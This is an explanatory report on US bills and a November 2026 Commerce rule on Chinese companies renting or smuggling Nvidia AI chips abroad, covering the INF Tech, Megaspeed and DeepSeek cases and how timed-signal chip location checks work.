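# What the US Congress has proposed on Chinese remote access to American AI chips abroad

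## How Chinese firms came to use American chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and AI developers use them by the thousand to train and run their models. Chinese companies have kept using them, partly through data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries where American firms can sell them more freely. Some rent time on another company's chips. Others, according to US prosecutors and members of Congress, have obtained their own through smugglers.

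Among the proposals before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act deals with renting chips, and the Chip Security Act deals with checking where exported chips are. Supporters want to put some provisions into the annual defence policy bill. The Commerce Department also issued a rule in November 2026. The effect of any of these measures depends on what the older law did and didn't cover.

### What the controls cover

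An export control forbids sending a listed item to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips. BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

An exporter may need a licence because the chip is powerful enough to cross BIS's technical thresholds, or because of its destination country, recipient or intended use. BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lesser power from the first policy to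 the second for buyers in China and Macau. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies and people that need a licence for American goods that other buyers can get without one. To add a company, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

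The controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A dealer in Malaysia who wants to ship an Nvidia server on to China needs a US licence, even if nobody involved is American. Since November 2023 BIS has also considered the buyer's ownership. *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the receiving office is. A Chinese company therefore cannot get around the controls by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, because it had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce certain other chip rules, and this older one still applied.

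For a long time, though, the subsidiary could rent the chips. ECRA defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, and an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. When an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Jakarta, the engineer sends data and gets results back, but the chip stays in Jakarta in its owner's possession. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS said that providing computing capacity is a service, which the regulations don't cover because they apply to items.

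This mattered little in 2009. It became a serious gap once computing power was scarce in AI, because a company can train a model on hardware it doesn't own. The 2023 headquarters rule did not close the gap, because it depends on who receives the chips rather than who uses them.

### Rental and diversion

Debate in Congress tends to conflate diversion with lawful rental. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user for which it was not licensed. It is already illegal, but hard to catch. Lawful rental means paying to use chips in a third-country data centre, one outside both the United States and China. It may involve no violation, and an inspector could count every chip in the data centre and find them all where the exporter said they would be.

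Smuggling and remote access also need different remedies. A location check can reveal that a server has been moved out of Malaysia, but not who is logging in to it. A licence requirement for remote access restricts a customer in Shanghai but does not stop smugglers from moving the chips themselves.

The best-documented rental case concerns INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres then sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, reportedly containing about 2,300 GPUs, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat runs them in Jakarta and rents the capacity to INF Tech. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have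 tracked how 2,300 Nvidia…* reports that Indosat paid about $100 million for the servers and bought them only after lining up INF Tech as a customer.

Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal. A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, the headquarters rule did not apply because Indosat is not a Chinese company, and INF Tech never took delivery of anything. The Chinese server maker Inspur, which has been on the US blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, but that stake did not stop the sale.

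Tom's Hardware reported that the chips are in Jakarta and that only the results of the computation go to Shanghai. PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", which by that account is wrong and makes a lawful rental sound like smuggling.

The evidence that chips were also diverted consists mostly of charges that courts have yet to test. The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, Tom's Hardware lists methods such as misdeclaring shipments, using shell companies, and removing GPUs from servers after inspectors had left.

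Singapore has also brought cases under its own fraud law. In March 2025 it added charges against three men over servers worth more than US$390 million that prosecutors suspect contained Nvidia chips, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. Press coverage often connects this case with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but Singapore's home affairs and law minister, K Shanmugam, named no Chinese buyer and said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a foreign request, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

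### Megaspeed

The case that has drawn the most attention in Washington, that of Megaspeed International, involves suspicions of both kinds. Megaspeed is a cloud computing company incorporated in Singapore, with affiliates elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

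In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Republican Senator Tom Cotton then wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate the company for diversion, according to Max A. Cherney of Reuters. But Indosat also provides remote service to a Chinese customer, INF Tech. If Megaspeed did nothing more than that, it is hard to say which rule it broke.

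Megaspeed is suspected of actually diverting chips because US officials noticed that the volume it imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a good reason to count the chips, but it does not establish where the missing ones are. They could be in a warehouse, an undisclosed building or China.

The US government has confirmed several steps of its investigation but very little about what it found. The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department described those steps in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents carried out an on-site check in Singapore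 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which suggests that no one had yet been charged.

Five days earlier, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had published *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2025, the country's police and customs service began investigating a group of companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they were then sent elsewhere. In February 2026, police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any such offence. But they found that she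 had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people remained under investigation.

The two governments describe their cooperation somewhat differently. Washington presents the June 2025 visit as a joint enforcement action with Singaporean officers. Singapore calls the visit a voluntary check and says that was when it first learned of any American interest in the company. It also complains that the American server maker Supermicro gave Singaporean police only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US authorities for help since July 2025 have produced little.

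BIS has to rely on foreign partners that enforce a different set of laws. Tom's Hardware reported that Singapore was looking into export control violations, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the suspected offences as domestic ones and says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. If a Singaporean company ships a chip onward in breach of US rules without lying to anyone in Singapore, the local police may have no case.

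On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item under the US regulations, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, and notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had happened. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) went further than BIS's published reason, describing Megaspeed as a firm that US authorities allege diverted chips to China. AsiaOne also reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore would continue its own investigation.

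Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections and takes export control law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). As of November 24, neither government had publicly established that Megaspeed sent any chips to China. That is the most important factual question in the case, and the census could settle it if Megaspeed publishes the results and outsiders can check them.

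### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

By then, Congress had been worrying about diverted chips for well over a year, largely because of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled American industry in January 2025. On April 16, 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its investigation of the company. One of its four main findings is that DeepSeek's model appears to run on Nvidia chips of types that the US restricted from export to China, reportedly tens of thousands of them. The other three concern user data flowing to China, censored answers, and the copying of American models.

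*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's announcement of the report, put the total at over 60,000 chips. That figure is an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025). A firmer piece of evidence is CyberScoop's report that DeepSeek had access to a computing cluster with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips belonging to High-Flyer, the trading firm run by DeepSeek's founder. But High-Flyer built that cluster before the October 2022 controls existed.

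The same problem affects most of the 60,000 chips, which SemiAnalysis broke down into roughly 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to fall just under the American limits at the time, and it could sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. The committee accused Nvidia of exploiting loopholes, but this is a complaint about where the government set the limits. Only the H100s, about a sixth of the total, would have needed an illegal route into China, and the evidence for them is an analyst's estimate.

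The committee first said that DeepSeek's chips "may have been" obtained by getting around US controls. Nine days later, it made the much stronger claim in its newsletter *The Select* (2025) that chips had been "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and third-party vendors.

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls, but the official made no supporting documents public. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3 model likewise reports 2,788,000 GPU-hours of training on H800s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*.

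The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later obtained internal Nvidia records containing the same figure, 2.788 million H800 hours, and quoted them in a January 28 letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Moolenaar presented the figure as proof that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier results from second-rate chips, and it may well be. It also weakens the idea that DeepSeek needed smuggled chips to train V3. The training would take about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using, compared with about two days on 60,000.

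Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's published number. The figure also leaves out earlier experiments, later models, and the chips needed to serve millions of users, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 as described and still owned thousands of H100s. DeepSeek seems to have had a large stock of Nvidia hardware, but the claim that it got a meaningful share of that stock illegally was unproven in April 2025, and the Nvidia records did not prove it.

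In the report's executive summary, the committee made two recommendations: expand export controls and enforce them better while addressing the risks from Chinese models, and prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. Neither mentions remote access, which is unsurprising because the chip findings concern hardware DeepSeek was thought to possess, and a rule on renting would not have covered it. Moolenaar took up remote access in the January 2026 letter, noting that the new H200 policy forbids licence holders to give China's military or security services remote access to the chips. He asked the Commerce Department how it would enforce this once the chips were inside China.

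## Requiring a licence for remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for using a chip over a network, as well as for shipping one. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026, a month after four senators introduced a narrower text, S. 3519. While the Senate considered the two bills, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that restricts much of the same business by different legal means.

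### How the bill works

ECRA lets the government control exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Most of the bill adds "remote access" wherever the law lists those three. ECRA's rules on licensing, enforcement and penalties would then apply to renting a chip much as they now apply to shipping one.

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the US House of Representatives passed defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The use counts as remote access, and can therefore require a licence under the bill, only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

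The bill does not ban rental, so if it became law, the Shanghai startup INF Tech could keep using its rented chips in Jakarta until Commerce made a finding and wrote a regulation. Commerce would also choose which chips and customers to cover, and how readily to grant licences. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any regulations it planned, but the bill sets no deadline for writing them and gives the committees no veto.

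Senator Dave McCormick's office announced the bill in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), writing that Commerce "can require a license" for a Chinese firm's rental if it determines that the access is a risk. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) is less accurate because it skips over that condition, reporting that the measure would prohibit foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a licence.

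The senators' text, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), uses the same method but is narrower on almost every point:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods, software and technology |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
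| Means of access | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but also outside the United States |
| Risk finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House wording would allow Commerce to regulate a British university's use of a cloud server, provided that it first made the risk finding. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, seems to have missed this. He told the House that the bill covers "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries in the table, but that is the Senate's definition and does not appear in the House text.

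The Senate text also uses a headquarters test like the one in the 2023 export rule, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the control by renting through a foreign subsidiary. "Rented computing infrastructure" means the customer rents processors and storage and runs its own software on them. A person in Shanghai who only typed questions into an American chatbot would use the same kind of chip but fall outside the Senate definition, though the House definition might include them.

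The House and Senate texts probably differ most in practice on the risk finding. The House text lets Commerce act on a predicted risk, while the Senate text requires a risk that the use of the item has already "demonstrated". The Senate bill's examples are training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automate cyberattacks or evade human control; using tools for offensive hacking; and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. INF Tech's work on finance and health care does not obviously fit any of these. But the list is open-ended, and Commerce could argue that other users of the same type of chip have already demonstrated the risk.

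Neither definition covers an engineer who flies to Jakarta and works in the same building as the servers. That access isn't remote.

### Votes and sponsors

The House has passed a bill of this name twice. It approved the first, H.R. 8152, by voice vote on September 9, 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee a day later, and it died there when that Congress ended.

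Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill on April 7, 2025, with three other Republicans and two Democrats. One of the Republicans was John Moolenaar, chairman of the select committee that investigated DeepSeek. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), as Lawler introduced it, was much broader than the version that passed. It required no risk finding, and it would have let Commerce extend the definition to "any other form of access" by regulation. The House added the risk finding and removed Commerce's power to extend the definition before it voted.

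The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0. The full House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House used a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), four members spoke, all in favour, so the debate does not show why 22 members voted no.

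Republican senators McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced S. 3519 on December 17, 2025. Both versions went to the Banking Committee, where the 2024 bill expired. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on November 16, 2026, still described Lawler's bill only as having passed the House. If the Senate passes its own text, the two chambers will have to settle the differences before a bill can become law.

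### Objections

The most obvious objection to the House text is that it is too broad. It covers any foreign person, any network connection and any item under US jurisdiction, and relies on the Secretary of Commerce to use only a small part of that power. Representative Bill Huizenga, another Republican sponsor, presented this breadth as an advantage because it gives every administration "authority and flexibility". That is a reasonable defence if one trusts every administration to use the power well. The Senate sponsors instead wrote limits into their text, which makes it harder to use.

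The House text also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". It does not change the standard for criminal guilt, but a company might face civil penalties for carelessness. The obvious target would be a cloud provider that should have noticed that its Singaporean customer was a front. But the wording applies negligence to the access, not to supplying it, and it is unclear what it would mean for a customer to log in negligently. Commerce would have to clarify this in its regulations.

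A provider would also need to identify its customer by tracing the company's owners, sometimes through several countries. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) describes this problem for a different BIS rule, on companies affiliated with blacklisted firms. The law firm warns that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies to collect the ownership data that BIS wants. It also found no commercial screening tool that could add up ownership across the various US blacklists. A test based on headquarters is easier to apply to a well-known company such as Alibaba, but not to a new shell company.

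However, BIS has required customer checks before. When it opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it made approval conditional on the recipients screening their own customers, partly to prevent unauthorised remote access, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. BIS evidently thinks that data centres can do this, though they may not do it well.

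The Senate sponsors address privacy and cost mainly through further study. After consulting the public and holding a roundtable with industry, Commerce would have to publish a report within a year of enactment on how to protect licence applicants' privacy, reduce their compliance costs and speed up decisions. It would also have to tell Congress how any planned regulation might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Commerce could issue its first regulations before finishing the report.

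The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would place a much lighter burden on providers by letting them report suspected misuse of their services voluntarily. This avoids the cost of a licensing system, but a provider could say nothing to keep a profitable customer, and a report would not in itself stop the rental. The two approaches could work together, since reports from providers are one way for Commerce to gather the evidence that the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act requires.

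### The Commerce rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public had a chance to comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment. The rule's origin is odd. According to the bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that the administration now uses for AI, under an executive order.)

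The central provision is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case, so this rule is not a ban either.

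The text covers data centres "wherever located" that serve companies from the embargoed countries, so the restrictions depend on the customer's nationality. Johnson instead describes them as applying to data centres in those countries. A ban on shipments to data centres in China would have added little to the existing controls.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the numerical precision of those operations, and aggregate TPP is the total across all the chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs under an earlier rule. At that rate, 12 million TPP is about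 760 GPUs. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are more powerful than those older GPUs, so together they would have more than three times the TPP limit.

The training that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model would take about five months on 760 GPUs as powerful as its H800s. A patient company could therefore do substantial training just under the limit, although it would struggle to keep up with rivals that have tens of thousands of chips. Splitting its work between two connected sites would not get around the limit, because the rule counts "linked data centers", those networked to share resources, as one. But the company could still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected providers and run separate projects on them.

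The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS's reason is that these do not pose the same threat. But a GPU used to recommend videos can later be used to train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption will have to either trust what its customers say they are running or monitor it, and monitoring raises the privacy objection again, more strongly.

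A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the INF Tech and Megaspeed cases both arose in Southeast Asia. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence but will need an end-use licence if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

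The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have a 90-day grace period, which, counted from that date, ends on February 17, 2027. Two press reports gave the wrong effective date. The Associated Press wrote on November 16 that the rule "took effect immediately", and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that it would take effect in 90 days. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

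### What the rule leaves to the bill

McCormick argued in December 2025 that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains AI models on American chips remotely. Eleven months later, BIS imposed a licence requirement by regulating the chip rather than the access itself. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reaffirmed its 2009 cloud computing opinion in 2014. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position without entirely overturning it.

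Under this approach, the server maker Aivres would need a licence to sell Indosat the same racks as in the INF Tech deal today, both because they are going to Indonesia and because Indosat plans to rent them to a Chinese company. Indosat would also need a licence if it had bought the servers for Indonesian customers and later rented them to Chinese ones. US export law can treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item.

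The rule is harder to apply to the actual deal, because the chips were already in Jakarta and serving INF Tech when it came out. No chips are being shipped, and their use has not changed. BIS tells data centres in this position to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious mainly for companies that want to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. The wording may reflect doubt about whether continuing an old rental breaks the law. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

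The bill would let Commerce require a licence for the rental itself, without identifying a shipment or a change of use. Commerce could also penalise the Chinese customer for logging in without a licence, whereas the rule's licence requirements apply to those who export, re-export or transfer the chips.

The bill would also cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies to chips that go abroad, so it does not require a licence when a company in Shanghai rents a thousand GPUs in Virginia. Both versions of the bill would let Commerce control that rental because the user is abroad. This gap in the rule is strange because it makes American data centres the easier option for a Chinese company that has lost access to one in Malaysia. The gap may suit American cloud providers, and it keeps the hardware where US authorities can inspect it, but it does little to stop China from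 training advanced models.

The House version goes further, covering any network connection and not only rented computing infrastructure. That could include a finished program that a provider runs on its own servers for customers to use online. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses a program on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has not received an export. Commerce could change that position under the House text if it made the risk finding.

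The rule is stronger than the bill in a few respects. It covers computing power provided to a Chinese company whether or not the company's engineers are on site, and it applies without a new risk finding by BIS. The Senate text requires demonstrated risk and, if enacted, might make the rule easier to challenge. A data centre operator could argue that Congress had decided when the government may control remote access, and that BIS had exceeded those limits. The operator could also quote the bill's sponsors, who have said repeatedly that existing law does not cover remote access.

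The bill also would not guarantee that the restrictions last. The November document also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Representative Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats in the House debate, credited that rule with steps against remote access. A later administration could repeal the November rule in the same way, and could decline to replace it because the bill leaves the risk finding to the Secretary of Commerce.

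## Checking where exported chips are

A licence requirement does little to stop smugglers, because they don't apply for licences. Congress's main proposal for catching them is the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced AI chips check that the chips have not ended up in China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it as S. 1705 on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties, led by Bill Huizenga, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House has since changed the bill to give the Commerce Department more time and far more choice about how the chips are checked.

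### The 2025 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips and computers in four export classifications, which include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and the servers built around them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for "location verification" on each product before it goes to a foreign country or is transferred within one. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or something physical, but it would have to use techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law.

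Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it, including by trying to fake its location. They would not have to look for such information.

Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have to study whether chips need further protection. They would consider ways to verify what work a chip is doing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off. They would also estimate the cost to smugglers of defeating each method at scale. Commerce would then have two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. Annual reviews would follow for three years, with advice on where the government could relax export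 controls for well-protected chips.

### What the House changed

A marked-up draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and adds on-site audits and company certifications to the list of acceptable mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length, keeps the one-year deadline and also accepts audits. Huizenga loosened the text again in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he drafted in June for the annual defence bill.

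| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and a draft rule at 270 |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| How far Commerce must go | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
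| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require them |
| Better mechanisms later | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |

The June text accepts periodic audits, timed signals, or periodic statements from an American company that it controls its chips and can account for all of them. Commerce could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Malaysia but require timed signals from a little-known local cloud company. That flexibility seems sensible, but it would also let a Commerce Department with little interest in the subject require very little.

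The 2026 texts change what the check must establish. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names. If a server licensed for Malaysia turned up in Thailand, an exporter who learned of it would have to report it under the 2025 bill, but not necessarily under the 2026 texts. Smugglers have used both countries as stops on the way to China, according to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), a letter from the bill's two lead sponsors. BIS could therefore lose an early warning.

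The March version's reporting requirement is in one way the strictest of the three. It requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have to be reported, even without evidence of smuggling. The June version keeps this wording but makes the whole reporting requirement optional.

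The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States or to chips not meant for data centres.

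The committee approved its version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The count appears in the official record, as reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and in an announcement from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which would leave no count, but it may have been describing an earlier step in the same session.

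*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by December 3, 2026, to put three chip-export bills into the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills under consideration in November, and its final wording may differ from all of these texts.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, for ten extra staff. It also estimated that the cost to private companies would be below $214 million a year, the federal threshold for a significant cost. That estimate leaves out the location checks themselves. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so the office does not count a licence's conditions as a mandate.

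CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates those costs at under $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers. Compliance staff and audits would cost extra. Designing a single leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million, so Nvidia could easily afford the technical part.

### How a timed signal gives a location

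The technical check in the House texts is a "ping", a short message between the chip and a "trusted landmark server", which is a secure computer at a known place. Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to compute an answer that no other chip could give, and the server measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

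Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

maximum distance = (200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 45 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Beijing. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would only raise the maximum distance to 1,500 km.

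Cables bend, and routers and the chip itself add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the calculated limit. These delays, and any that a smuggler adds, make the check less precise, but they never make a distant chip look near. To do that, a smuggler would have to make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows.

The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted location than at detecting one that isn't. A response that takes 60 milliseconds could come from Beijing, or from Kuala Lumpur over a bad connection. A chip that doesn't respond could be in China, in a warehouse or switched off. So the burden has to be on the owner to show that a chip is where it should be, as the March reporting rule would have required.

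CSIS describes critics' concern that smugglers could fool the check with proxies, artificial delays or virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. These tricks work well against a system that only looks up a chip's internet address. In a timed check, a VPN only adds distance, and an artificial delay makes the chip look farther away. A computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Beijing only if it had the chip's secret key. But a smuggler who has the chip can take months trying to extract the key, so the method's reliability depends on how well the key is protected.

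Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from the Georgetown research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait.

Timing measurements can't show who is renting the chip, so INF Tech's servers in Jakarta would pass a location check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposes the bill, notes that a server in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

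### Feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor who designed computer chips during his scientific career, said Nvidia had told him otherwise, in an account MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this".

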